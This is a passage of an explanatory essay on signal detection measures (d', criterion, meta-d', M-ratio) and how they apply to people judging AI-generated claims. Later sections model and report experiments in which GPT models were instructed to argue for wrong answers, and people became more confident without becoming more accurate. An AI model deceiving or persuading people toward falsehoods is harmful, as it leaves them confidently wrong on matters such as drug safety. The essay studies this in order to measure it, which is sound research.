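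An M-ratio near 1 doesn't rule out either kind of movement, because the two can offset each other. Suppose her verdict criterion is at −0.5 or 0.5 and, independently, high confidence requires evidence 0.5 or 1.5 from the midpoint. The first movement alone would give an M-ratio of 1.27 and the second alone 0.77, but together they give 1.03.

### Two blocks in one analysis

The criterion can also hold steady for a while and then jump. Suppose the reader judges one block of claims strictly, with her criterion at 0.75, and an equally long block leniently, with her criterion at −0.75:

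| | True claims called true | False claims called true | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict block | 50.0% | 6.7% | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Lenient block | 93.3% | 50.0% | 1.50 | −0.75 |
| Both blocks pooled | 71.7% | 28.3% | 1.15 | 0 |

Both blocks give the correct d' when analysed separately. Pooling them lowers d' by almost a quarter, because z-values don't average the way percentages do. The pooled criterion also misleadingly suggests that the reader had no leaning either way, when she leaned heavily one way or the other on every claim.

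The order of the claims does not affect these figures. The pooled counts would be identical if she alternated between medical claims, which she judges strictly, and sports claims, which she judges leniently.

The M-ratio again depends on whether her confidence criteria move with the verdict criterion. If they stay at −1 and 1 in both blocks, the M-ratio is 1.63, as in the last row of the earlier table. If they move with the verdict criterion, always 1 away from it, meta-d' is 1.27 and the M-ratio is 1.11. Both values are too high, since her M-ratio within each block is exactly 1.

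The result was exactly 1 when the criterion was normally distributed, but it isn't here, even though the criterion still moves together with the confidence criteria and its standard deviation is still 0.75. A criterion with only two positions isn't normally distributed, so x − c isn't either. For true claims, half of the values of x − c come from a bell curve centred at 0 and half from one centred at 1.5. The combined curve has a flatter top and thinner tails than a normal curve with the same spread, and meta-d' is sensitive to the tails.

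### Evidence that isn't normally distributed

Simulations by Arnold, Clendinen and colleagues (2024), in *The Precision Test of metacognitive sensitivity and confidence criteria*, show how sensitive M-ratios are to the shape of the evidence distribution. The simulated observers judged which way a pattern tilted, and their confidence came from exactly the same evidence as their verdicts. When that evidence was normally distributed, M-ratios clustered loosely around 1. When it was slightly skewed or had fatter tails, almost all the M-ratios were more than 5% too low. The error grew as the confidence criteria moved outward, and in one set of simulations the lowest M-ratios were under 0.75.

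Fat tails have this effect because verdicts depend on how much of each curve lies on either side of the criterion, which is near the middle, while high confidence depends on the extremes. If the tails are fat, evidence strongly favours the wrong answer more often than the normal model predicts. The observer is then highly confident about more of her mistakes, and the fit gives a low meta-d'. Arnold and colleagues cite studies suggesting that fat tails are common in visual perception, and warn that the usual checks can miss departures from normality large enough to bias meta-d'.

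A moving criterion can also produce fat tails. Suppose the reader's criterion stays at 0 for half the claims and varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 for the other half, while her confidence always depends on the distance from the current criterion. The pooled d' is 1.15, the same as for the strict and lenient blocks, but the M-ratio is 0.83 instead of 1.11. She loses no information between verdict and confidence in either case, so whether her insight seems poor or unusually good depends only on how her criterion moved.

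Fat tails in the evidence could also explain part of the drop in d' in the dots experiment, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to noise. Fat tails would lower d' at outlying thresholds even if those thresholds never moved.

Arnold and colleagues propose a different measure, the Precision Test, which uses stimuli that vary in small steps, such as patterns tilted from far left to far right. The researcher plots how often a person says "right" at each tilt. This curve rises from 0% to 100% and is steeper when the person's judgements are more consistent. A second curve shows how often the person says "right" with high confidence, and a third shows how often they give any response other than "left" with high confidence. The researcher fits a cumulative normal curve to each and compares the steepness of the two confidence curves with that of the first. If confidence comes from the same evidence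 as the verdict, and the thresholds for both are equally steady, all three curves should be equally steep.

In the simulations with skewed or fat-tailed evidence, this ratio stayed within 5% of 1 for observers with perfect metacognition. It fell below that range for nearly all observers whose confidence criteria varied at random. The improvement came mainly from testing several tilts instead of two, and the researchers recommend at least three. With only two, the Precision Test also made ideal observers appear to lack insight, though less than meta-d' did.

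The test would be hard to apply to AI-generated claims, which don't usually come in small steps between clearly false and clearly true. A researcher could use claims about quantities, such as the height of a building, that are wrong by varying amounts. Even then, the test wouldn't identify which threshold had moved. If all the thresholds move together, all three curves flatten equally and the ratio stays at 1. If only the verdict threshold moves, and stays between the confidence thresholds, only the verdict curve flattens and the ratio exceeds 1.

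### Can criterion noise be measured?

In the formula for d', variation in the evidence and variation in the criterion affect her verdicts only through their total, 1 + s². A person with clear evidence and an erratic criterion can therefore give the same responses as one with less clear evidence and a steady criterion. Benjamin, Diaz and Wee (2009), in *Signal Detection With Criterion Noise*, point out that researchers can't separate the two by theory alone. They have to change one kind of variation without changing the other.

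There are several reasons to think the threshold varies. People tend to give longer runs of the same response than chance would produce. They also have to remember where they set their thresholds, which should be harder with more confidence levels. In one experiment, people distinguished studied from unstudied words better with yes-or-no answers than with a four-point scale, and better with four points than with eight. If each extra threshold adds noise, a fine-grained confidence scale could make readers seem worse at judging claims than they are.

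In their own experiment, nineteen students studied 210 words, then saw one, two or four words at a time and judged whether they had studied them. The words in each group were either all studied or all new. Averaging the evidence from four words should reduce its variance to a quarter, but the student still compares the average with a single criterion, so the criterion's variance should stay the same. Without criterion noise, discrimination should therefore double, from 0.64 with one word to 1.28 with four. It rose to 1.10.

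Criterion noise would explain the shortfall, and Benjamin and colleagues fitted several models and concluded that this noise was substantial. But a student who paid less attention to each word in a group of four would also fall short of doubling. The interpretation therefore depends on how people combine the words, which the experiment could not measure directly.

In *On the measurement of criterion noise in Signal Detection Theory* (2012), Kellen, Klauer and Singmann reanalysed the data, ran a new kind of experiment, and found very little criterion noise in either. They argued that the ordinary model accounts for recognition memory about as well without it. Benjamin objected in *Where is the criterion noise in recognition?* (2013) that the reanalysis had rejected every model in which people use the same criteria for one word as for four. Benjamin also questioned the new experiment's assumption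 that people have no bias when they rank items. Kellen, Klauer and Singmann (2013) replied with further analyses in a paper with the same title as their 2012 one.

The disagreement is about random variation in the criterion during memory tests with uniform materials, which give people little reason to shift it. Even if that variation is small, people may still apply different standards to AI answers on different subjects and in different styles. Benjamin and colleagues treat shifts in response to the item as systematic variation, separate from noise, and cite evidence that people shift their criterion according to how common a word is.

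### Following the criterion over time

A criterion that drifts slowly leaves more evidence than one that varies independently for each item. If a reader is lenient now, she will probably still be lenient on the next claim, so her extra "true" verdicts will come in clusters. Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, use these clusters to estimate where the criterion was on each trial. They designed the model for perception experiments, but the same equations could describe verdicts about claims:

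log-odds of "true" on claim t = w·u(t) + x(t)

x(t) = b + a·x(t − 1) + random change

Here u(t) contains what the researcher knows about the claim and the preceding responses, such as whether the claim is true and what the reader said last time. The weights w measure how strongly these influence her verdict. The term x(t) is her current leaning towards "true", and a higher x(t) is equivalent to a lower criterion for saying "true". The constant b allows for a lasting leaning. The value of a, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the current leaning carries over to the next claim, and the variance of the random change determines how much the leaning tends to shift at random each time.

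Like Fleming's method for M-ratios, the model is hierarchical, so it uses the rest of the group's data to help estimate each person's weights, carry-over and amount of movement. A computer repeatedly draws plausible values for one set of unknowns while holding the others fixed. This produces a range of probable positions for the criterion on every trial.

In simulated data from 50 people with 500 trials each, the estimated and true positions of the criterion had an average correlation of 0.84 in a representative dataset. Individual correlations with 500 trials ranged from 0.59 to 0.96, so the method tracks the criterion much better for some people than for others. Assuming a fixed criterion made people seem less sensitive to the stimulus than they were and made each response seem to influence the next. The method avoided both errors. A slow drift in the criterion produces runs of the same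 response even when earlier responses have no influence.

Vloeberghs and colleagues then applied the model to real data from 20 people who each made 2,790 perceptual judgements. The carry-over ranged from 0.81 to 0.96, so half of any temporary leaning disappeared within about three to 17 trials. The variance of the random change ranged from 0.05 to 0.35. If the formula above holds approximately for this slightly different model, movement of the criterion would lower d' by roughly 7% for someone with a carry-over of 0.9 and a variance of 0.1.

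The method only partly solves the earlier problem. If a credulous mood makes every claim seem a little truer to a reader for a few minutes, her verdicts will be the same as if her criterion had dropped. Benjamin and colleagues make a similar point about a distracted participant, whose lapses might distort either the evidence or the criterion. Clusters of responses are good evidence that something is drifting, but not good evidence that the criterion is drifting.

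### Does confidence follow the criterion?

It matters whether people judge their confidence from the criterion they are currently using, because the four kinds of movement affect the M-ratio very differently. Vloeberghs, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Trial-by-trial Fluctuations in Decision Criterion Shape Decision Confidence*, tested whether they do, using 15 existing datasets (382 people and 463,088 trials). They estimated the criterion on each trial with the hierarchical model, then examined whether it predicted confidence.

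Applied to claims, this predicts that when a reader becomes stricter about saying "true", she should become more confident about false claims and less confident about true ones, because false claims are now further from her criterion on average and true ones are closer. The researchers found the corresponding pattern across the 15 datasets combined (p < 0.001) and in 13 individually. *Trial-by-trial fluctuations in decision criterion shape confidence*, a fuller account of the research, reports the pattern in 14 of the 15, and also in response times, pupil-linked arousal and a neural marker of confidence.

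This is better explained by all the thresholds moving together than by only the threshold for saying "true" moving. If the confidence thresholds stayed fixed outside the range of the moving one, a person's confidence in true and false claims wouldn't depend on how strict they were at the time. Thresholds that drift together could also explain why people's confidence on one trial resembles their confidence on the last, since the drift would affect both trials.

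However, the result doesn't establish that confidence follows the criterion completely. A partial connection would produce the same pattern but could leave the M-ratio somewhat above 1. The estimates may also exaggerate the connection, because the model uses the response on each trial to help estimate the criterion for that trial. When someone correctly rejects a false claim, her "false" response slightly raises the model's estimate of how strict her criterion was, and she is also likely to be more confident than if she had wrongly accepted the claim. Some association could therefore arise even if confidence didn't depend on the criterion. Estimating each criterion only from neighbouring trials would be a cleaner test.

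Deliberately shifting the criterion might seem to give a conflicting result. Rahnev analysed Locke and colleagues' data from ten people, who each completed 700 trials in each of seven conditions. The experimenters changed how often each answer was correct (25%, 50% or 75% of the time), how many points it earned, or both. People moved their criteria substantially in response (p < 0.001), but none of the 17 measures of metacognition, including meta-d' and the M-ratio, differed significantly between conditions (all p > 0.13).

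The two findings are compatible because Rahnev calculated the scores separately for each condition. A criterion that moves between conditions but stays fixed within each one doesn't violate the model. The strict and lenient blocks above, for example, each gave the correct d' and an M-ratio of 1. Smaller fluctuations probably continued within every condition. If confidence followed them, they would have lowered d' and meta-d' by about the same proportion, so the M-ratio would have changed little. If they were about equally large in all seven conditions, they would not have created differences between conditions either.

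With only ten people and a two-level confidence scale, the analysis could easily have missed modest effects. For example, d' did not change significantly between conditions, whereas Zheng and colleagues found a small drop at shifted criteria with hundreds of participants. The analysis is reassuring about readers with different leanings, provided each keeps to a steady criterion, but it doesn't justify pooling claims that one reader judged by different standards. Locke and colleagues knew which trials belonged together because they had set the odds and rewards themselves, but a researcher who shows people a mixture of AI answers usually has no record of when each person's standards changed.

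## How does persuasion show up in a signal detection analysis?

When an AI argues for one side of each claim, the researcher knows which way it is trying to move the reader. A simple model assumes that the argument shifts the reader's evidence by a fixed amount, towards "true" when the AI argues that the claim is true and towards "false" when it argues that the claim is false. The same size of shift can double the reader's d', reduce it to zero or leave it unchanged, depending on which claims the AI argues are true.

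Take the reader from the previous section again, with a d' of 1.5 and a criterion of 0. Without the AI, her evidence averages 0.75 for true claims and −0.75 for false ones. If the push is also 0.75, claims and arguments can combine in four ways:

| Claim | The AI argues that it is | Average evidence | Reader says "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1.5 | 93.3% |
| True | False | 0 | 50.0% |
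| False | True | 0 | 50.0% |
| False | False | −1.5 | 6.7% |

### Four kinds of persuader

Different persuaders produce different mixtures of these rows:

| The AI | True claims called true | False claims called true | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't argue | 77.3% | 22.7% | 1.50 | 0 | 77.3% |
| Affirms every claim | 93.3% | 50.0% | 1.50 | −0.75 | 71.7% |
| Always argues for the truth | 93.3% | 6.7% | 3.00 | 0 | 93.3% |
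| Always argues against the truth | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Takes sides at random | 71.7% | 28.3% | 1.15 | 0 | 71.7% |

An AI that affirms everything moves both bell curves to the right by 0.75. The distance between them stays the same, so d' doesn't change. Her criterion is still at 0, but the midpoint between the curves is now at 0.75, so c is −0.75. If she reports high confidence when the evidence is more than 1 from her criterion, her M-ratio is 1 with or without the AI, but the share of all claims that she gets wrong with high confidence doubles from 4% to 8%. A researcher who reported only d' and the M-ratio would miss this increase.

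Cues about what is likely can have a similar effect in perception experiments. Tarasi, Pasini and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal Alpha‐Band Modulation*, told 75 people before each display that a target had a 33%, 50% or 67% chance of appearing. Average c was 0.69 after the low-probability cue and −0.02 after the high-probability one, while d' did not differ significantly. People were more confident when their answer agreed with the cue, but meta-d' stayed between 1.01 and 1.08.

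The truthful AI doubles d' and the deceptive one reduces it to zero, although the reader treats both the same way. An AI that argues for a random side lowers d' because pooling its claims has the same effect as pooling the strict and lenient blocks in the previous section. If the researcher instead sorts those claims by what the AI argued, d' is 1.5 both for the claims it affirmed and for those it denied. Sorting them by whether the AI was right gives a d' of 3.0 when it was right and 0 when it was wrong.

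Witt, Taylor and colleagues describe the same problem in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. Their example is an illusion in which two moving objects seem to bounce off each other if a sound plays as they meet. Playing the sound only when the objects really bounce would raise d', and playing it only when they pass through each other would lower it. In either case, researchers couldn't tell whether the sound had changed what people saw or only what they answered.

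Treating the push as fixed in size is a simplification. If some arguments work better than others, and the push has a mean and standard deviation of 0.75, the extra variation acts like criterion noise. The AI that affirms everything then lowers d' to 1.2, and the truthful one raises it only to 2.4. It may also be easier to argue well for a true claim. If the push were 0.75 for true claims and 0.25 for false ones, the AI that affirms everything would raise d' to 2.0.

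Persuasive text might also raise confidence without favouring either verdict, an effect the model leaves out. Rahnev's *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* reviews experiments in which people judged which of two overlaid patterns had the higher contrast. People were more confident when both patterns were strong than when both were weak, even at the same accuracy. Similarly, an answer full of technical detail could make a reader more confident in whichever verdict she reaches.

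### When d' becomes negative

If the AI always argues against the truth, d' is 1.5 minus twice the push. Any push above 0.75 therefore makes it negative, and false claims then seem truer to the reader than true ones:

| Push against the truth | d' | Accuracy | Right verdicts with high confidence | Wrong verdicts with high confidence | Meta-d' | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 77% | 52% | 18% | 1.5 | 1 |
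| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 38% | 26% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 50% | 32% | 32% | 0 | Undefined |
| 1.25 | −1.0 | 31% | 22% | 45% | −1.0 | 1 |

In the last row, the reader is twice as likely to be highly confident when she is wrong as when she is right. Before the AI started arguing, a claim with an evidence value of 1 was true 82% of the time. Now such a claim is true only 27% of the time, but it seems just as convincing.

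Her M-ratio is nevertheless −1 divided by −1, or 1, the same as for a reader whose confidence makes full use of good evidence. If she were less confident when wrong, meta-d' would be positive and the M-ratio negative, so more useful ratings would get a lower score. Taking the logarithm doesn't help, because both ratios of 1 become 0. Meta-d' is still interpretable, since a negative value means confidence is higher on errors.

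Perception researchers often exclude people with a negative d'. Zheng and colleagues applied their exclusion rules to each condition separately to remove all negative values, which could have inflated their noise estimates. That is reasonable in a dot-counting task, where nobody is trying to mislead the participants. But in a persuasion experiment, the same rule would exclude the readers the AI had deceived most.

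### Did the evidence move, or the criterion?

The calculations so far assume that the argument changes how true a claim seems. It might instead change how much evidence the reader wants before she agrees. Let x be her evidence before the AI affirms a claim. If the argument adds 0.75 to the evidence, she says "true" when x + 0.75 is above 0. If it lowers her criterion from 0 to −0.75, she says "true" when x is above −0.75. These conditions are the same, so she gives the same verdict on every claim in both cases.

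Verdicts depend only on the distance between the evidence and the criterion, so collecting more of them can't show whether the evidence or the criterion moved. This is true of changes in d' as well as in c. A reader could get a d' of 3.0 with the truthful AI just by lowering her criterion whenever the AI argues "true" and raising it whenever the AI argues "false".

Witt and colleagues use the Müller-Lyer illusion to demonstrate the problem. In this illusion, the direction of the arrow tails at the ends of a line makes it look longer or shorter. They simulated ten observers judging whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). The tails changed the perceived length by 13%, and the criterion stayed at 6 cm. This purely perceptual effect appeared in c and not in d'. When they simulated a shift in the criterion instead, they got about the same values of d' and c as in the first simulation.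 Several published studies had treated a change in c as proof that an illusion affected people's decisions and not their perception.

Tasks in which people detect whether something is present can partly avoid this problem. If a manipulation affects only the signal, the trials without a signal provide a fixed baseline. Persuasion leaves no such baseline, because the AI can argue for false claims as easily as for true ones.

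### Compliance or conviction?

Confidence ratings might distinguish convinced readers from compliant ones, which verdicts can't do. A convinced reader finds the claim more plausible after reading the argument. A compliant reader finds it no more plausible than before but goes along with the AI when she is unsure, perhaps to save effort or because she thinks the experimenter expects it.

With a push of 0.75, an AI that affirms everything changes 22% of the reader's verdicts, all from "false" to "true". If she is convinced, she should be least confident at the new boundary between her verdicts. If she merely complies, she should still be least confident at the old one:

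| Evidence before the AI argues "true" | Verdict afterwards | Distance from the point of lowest confidence, if convinced | The same distance, if compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | False | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| −0.75 | New boundary | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 (old boundary) | True | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.75 | True | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The persuaded verdicts nearest the old boundary are the most useful for telling compliant readers from convinced ones, because a compliant reader gives them with very little confidence and a convinced reader is moderately sure of them.

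Gallagher, Suddendorf and Arnold (2019), in *Confidence as a diagnostic tool for perceptual aftereffects*, tested this idea with moving dots. Watching dots drift one way for several seconds makes later dots seem to drift the other way. Fifteen people watched leftward or rightward motion, then judged the direction of new displays in which up to 30% of the dots moved together. The boundary between "left" and "right" judgments differed by 23 percentage points between the two conditions. The point of lowest confidence differed by 20 points, a shift statistically indistinguishable from the shift in judgments.

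In a second experiment, participants first watched dots moving at random below an arrow. The researchers told them to answer with the arrow's direction, or in another version the opposite direction, whenever they couldn't tell which way the test dots were moving. Complying with these instructions moved the verdict boundary by 13 to 15 points but the point of lowest confidence by only about half a point.

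Gallagher, Suddendorf and Arnold then applied the test to a disputed case in *The implied motion aftereffect changes decisions, but not confidence* (2021). After looking at photographs of things moving in one direction, people more often judged that dots were moving in the opposite direction. Their point of lowest confidence did not shift significantly, which suggests that the photographs had changed their answers without changing what they saw.

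If the AI were deceptive, the two kinds of reader would differ greatly in how confident they were about their mistakes. At a push of 1.25 against the truth, both have a d' of −1, and the convinced reader is highly confident about 45% of her wrong verdicts. The compliant reader goes against the AI only when her own evidence strongly contradicts it. If her confidence still depends on that evidence, with the same thresholds of −1 and 1, she is highly confident about all her right verdicts and only 6% of her wrong ones. She is as easy to mislead as the convinced reader, but given time, she could find most of her mistakes by checking the verdicts she was less confident about.

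### Confidence can move without conviction

The point of lowest confidence can also move when nothing looks different. In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 204 people who judged whether lines were longer or shorter than a reference line. The researchers biased these judgements with the Müller-Lyer illusion, by making one answer correct three times as often as the other, or by deducting five points for one kind of mistake and one point for the other. On some trials, participants reproduced the line's length with a mouse instead of judging it.

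Only the illusion changed the lengths that people reproduced, but all three manipulations moved the point of lowest confidence, whether people gave their confidence with the verdict or afterwards. So Gallagher's result for instructed guesses doesn't extend to every bias that doesn't change perception. Gallagher and colleagues had acknowledged that spontaneous biases might behave differently from instructed ones.

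People also differ in how they set their confidence thresholds. *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments* (Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues, 2020) compared participants with an ideal observer, whose confidence depends on the odds but not the payoffs, since earning more points for "left" doesn't make "left" any more likely. None of the participants behaved that way. Some kept their confidence thresholds around the neutral point whatever the odds and payoffs, and would look compliant on Gallagher's test. Others moved their thresholds along with the criterion that earned the most points, and would look convinced even when only the payoffs had changed.

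The relative size of the two shifts may be more informative. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues found that the illusion moved confidence more than verdicts, while the odds and penalties moved verdicts more than confidence. This analysis was exploratory and used only one illusion. Many participants were also psychology students, who may have recognized the illusion and corrected their verdicts but not their confidence. Readers who know that an AI is trying to persuade them might do the same. Some evidence about odds also conflicts with this result. In the experiments in *Prior information differentially affects discrimination decisions and subjective confidence reports*, people underweighted prior information, but less so in their confidence than in their decisions.

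The test is therefore better at identifying compliance than conviction. If a reader's verdicts shift but her confidence stays lowest at the old boundary, she probably isn't convinced. If the point of lowest confidence shifts too, she may be convinced, or all her thresholds may have shifted together, as seems to happen when the criterion drifts on its own.

### Why claims are harder to test than dots

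Gallagher and colleagues could locate the point of lowest confidence because they controlled the strength of the motion and showed each strength many times. Claims have no such scale. A researcher could rank them by how many other readers call them true without the AI, but a claim that one reader doubts may be common knowledge to another. A reader also can't judge the same claim ten times as if it were new.

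Reproducing a line has no obvious equivalent for AI-generated claims, either. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023), in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, introduced the line task because they wanted a measure that didn't depend on people's decision criteria. They also found that modelling response times alone couldn't separate perceptual biases from other biases. For a claim about a quantity, such as a city's population, readers could give their own estimate, but a compliant reader might copy the AI's figure.

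Telling people to report only what they think may not stop penalties from shifting their answers. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* describes an experiment in which people rated how clearly they had seen a faint square, from "no experience" to "a clear experience". The researchers penalized either missed squares or false reports, but told participants to keep answering based on what they had experienced. Average c was still −0.59 under one penalty and 0.60 under the other, and the shift affected every level of the scale.

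A deeper difficulty is that an AI's opinion can be legitimate evidence. The opinion of a usually reliable source bears on whether a claim is true, whereas points for saying "left" have no bearing on which way the dots are moving. A reader may find a claim odd but sincerely believe it because they remember that the AI is normally right about such things, in which case they are neither complying nor convinced by the argument.

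The model can represent this kind of trust as a push. If half the claims are true and the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the reader's, the ideal push is the logarithm of the odds that the AI is right, divided by the reader's d'. For an AI that is right 75% of the time and a reader with a d' of 1.5, that is ln(3)/1.5, or 0.73. The push of 0.75 in the examples above is therefore very close to ideal for such an AI, and it would raise the reader's accuracy from 77% to about 82%.

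### Is a misled reader's metacognition at fault?

Now suppose the AI deceives her on every claim with a push of 0.5. Her meta-d' falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so her confidence is much worse at separating her right verdicts from her wrong ones, but her M-ratio is still 1. Whether her metacognition has got worse depends on what she could be expected to know about her evidence.

One view is that her metacognition is working properly on bad evidence. She is more confident when a claim seems more clearly true or false, as an ideal observer with the same evidence would be. If the AI has usually been right before, trusting it is reasonable, and she can't lower her confidence in response to a deception she can't detect. Tarasi and colleagues similarly suggest that letting expectations affect confidence may help keep people's judgements stable when the evidence is noisy, and need not be a metacognitive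 failure. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues add that any such score depends on what the experimenter has decided is the right answer. Someone who says that a line looks longer under the Müller-Lyer illusion may be reporting their experience accurately, even if the answer is scored as wrong.

The opposing view is that judging the quality of one's evidence is a large part of metacognition. A reader who knows that the AI has to argue for an assigned side should give no weight to which side it takes, just as an observer should ignore payoffs when rating her confidence. Locke and colleagues call failures to ignore payoffs "metacognitive mistakes". If the reader corrected for the push, her d' and meta-d' would both return to 1.5. The M-ratio can't detect her failure to correct for it, because it takes the evidence behind her verdicts as given.

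The objection about the experimenter's right answer is weaker for claims than for illusions. Whether two drugs are safe together doesn't depend on the observer the way the apparent length of a line does, and a patient who is confidently wrong about it may be harmed even if her confidence was reasonable. What she knew about the AI matters more for deciding whether her metacognition was at fault. If she had no reason to suspect the AI, her confidence was a sound response to misleading evidence. If she knew it was arguing for an assigned side and believed it just as readily, we can fairly call that poor metacognition, even though her M-ratio would be the same in both cases.

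## What have persuasion experiments found about confidence and accuracy?

When researchers have an AI argue for an assigned answer, people usually move toward that answer, and they can become much more confident without becoming more accurate. Researchers designed these experiments to measure persuasion, so it is harder to tell whether people are still more confident in their right verdicts than in their wrong ones. The values of d' and c below are calculated from the reported percentages using the usual formulas.

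### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that used 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. In one question, people had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool (it falls). People in the first experiment got 49% of the questions right, no better than guessing.

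Each participant answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. Depending on the condition, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

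Some people saw the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer on the fifth question:

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Confidence beforehand | Adviser always right so far | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
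| 3 | AI | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 95% | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 95% | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | AI | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

People took account of the AI's record only if they had feedback. Without it, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them about as often as one that had been right four times. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so the difference in their results could have come from differences between their participants. But Experiment 3 assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern.

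Some people would have changed an uncertain answer anyway, so these percentages need a baseline. Jones and colleagues assume that the probability of switching by chance is half of one minus the person's initial confidence, so it falls from 50% for somebody with no idea to zero for somebody who is certain. The baseline is about 40% in Experiment 1 and 2.8% in Experiment 3. After the AI had given four wrong answers with feedback, the switching rate was still significantly above the baseline in Experiment 1 (61%, p = 0.007), but not in Experiment 3 (21%, p = 0.067). No group answered the questions twice without an adviser, so the experiments didn't test the assumption behind the baseline. If people who say they are 95% sure often change their minds on a second reading, 2.8% is too low.

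Each hint was a single sentence giving the AI's answer. Across all conditions of Experiment 3, hints changed 17% of answers and conversations changed 42%, although the AI was always wrong and people had started out right and nearly certain. A good track record increased agreement with both hints and conversations, by amounts that did not differ significantly. People may therefore have learned only that the AI's answer was a good or bad clue, without developing any deeper trust in the AI.

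In Experiment 4, the AI was GPT-5, and some people talked to another participant instead. Over all five conversations, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. The AI already had a lead in the first conversation (83% against 50%), before either kind of adviser had a track record. Only the AI benefited significantly from having been right before. Human advisers often didn't know much about the answer they had to defend, so people may not have given them credit for being right.

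Feedback also changed people's thresholds for agreeing with the AI during the experiment. In Experiment 1, when the AI argued against their answer, people's agreement with the always-wrong AI fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth, while their agreement with the always-right AI rose from 80% to 95%. Pooling these conversations would therefore combine judgements made with different thresholds.

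### More confident, but no more accurate

On the fifth question in Experiment 1, average confidence rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% afterwards, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. The AI persuaded people of false answers 82% of the time and of true ones 76% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.46).

The rise in overconfidence is somewhat smaller than it appears from these figures. On this scale, 0% means guessing, and a guess between two answers is right half the time. If we read the scale as the baseline does, 21% confidence means about a 60% chance of being right, and 76% means 88%. On that reading, people were about 10 points overconfident before the conversation and 41 points afterwards.

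Part of the rise may also be regression to the mean. The fifth question was the one each person had been least sure of among either her right answers or her wrong ones. A very low rating partly reflects a passing doubt, so a second rating would probably have been higher even without an adviser. But people's average confidence across all the questions was only about 64%, so even a full return to the average would leave 12 points of the rise unexplained. Regression also can't explain why four people in five adopted the adviser's answer.

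If agreement with the adviser counts as a verdict of "true", the 76% and 82% give a d' of −0.21 and a c of −0.81. People were very ready to agree and couldn't tell the AI's good arguments from its bad ones. The researchers had picked the fifth question so that about half of people's starting answers were right, which means people had no sensitivity to lose. The experiment therefore can't show that persuasion reduced sensitivity, only that conversation failed to create it.

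The reported averages also allow a rough type 2 comparison. People began with 21% confidence against the adviser's answer, or −21 on a scale from −100 to 100. Jones and colleagues report shifts of 37 points toward false answers and 29 toward true ones, which are half the shifts on this scale. Average confidence in the adviser's answer therefore ended at −21 + 74 = 53 when the answer was false and −21 + 58 = 37 when it was true. If confidence in a false answer is counted as negative, these become −53 and 37, which average −8.

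Let R be average confidence on right final answers and W average confidence on wrong ones. Then

0.47R + 0.53W = 76

0.47R − 0.53W = −8

which gives an R of about 72% and a W of about 79%. People seem to have been no surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. The 7-point difference in the wrong direction means little, since it depends on the non-significant difference between 37 and 29. The calculation also assumes that people had been equally confident in their right and wrong starting answers. The corresponding figures for Experiment 4, where people had started out confident, are about 77% and 80%.

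These estimates compare different people, because each person contributed only one final answer. A person might be more confident when she is right than when she is wrong, but the estimates might not show this if other people use the scale differently. Even all five conversations would be far too few to estimate one person's meta-d'. The 30 answers that people gave beforehand are a little more informative. About a fifth of initial answers across the experiments were given with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. So people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy on these questions before any AI tried to persuade them.

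### When the truth has an advantage

People did better at resisting false arguments when they had been confident to begin with:

| Fifth question | Persuaded when the adviser was right | Persuaded when the adviser was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, people initially unsure (Experiment 1) | 76% | 82% | −0.21 | −0.81 |
| AI, people initially confident (Experiment 4) | 78% | 63% | 0.44 | −0.55 |
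| Human adviser, people initially confident (Experiment 4) | 65% | 33% | 0.83 | 0.03 |

Experiment 4 included both true and false arguments, so its data can separate discrimination from readiness to agree, at least at the group level. People discriminated somewhat better with human advisers and were much less inclined to agree with them. The difference in discrimination could be due to chance, as the advantage for true answers did not differ significantly between the two kinds of adviser (p = 0.27). Human advisers had particular trouble defending false answers when they had chosen the right answer themselves, succeeding only 26% of the time.

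Experiment 3 can't distinguish between people becoming more willing to agree with anything and becoming worse at recognizing bad arguments. The fifth question was always one the person had answered correctly, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 71%, but either change would produce that drop.

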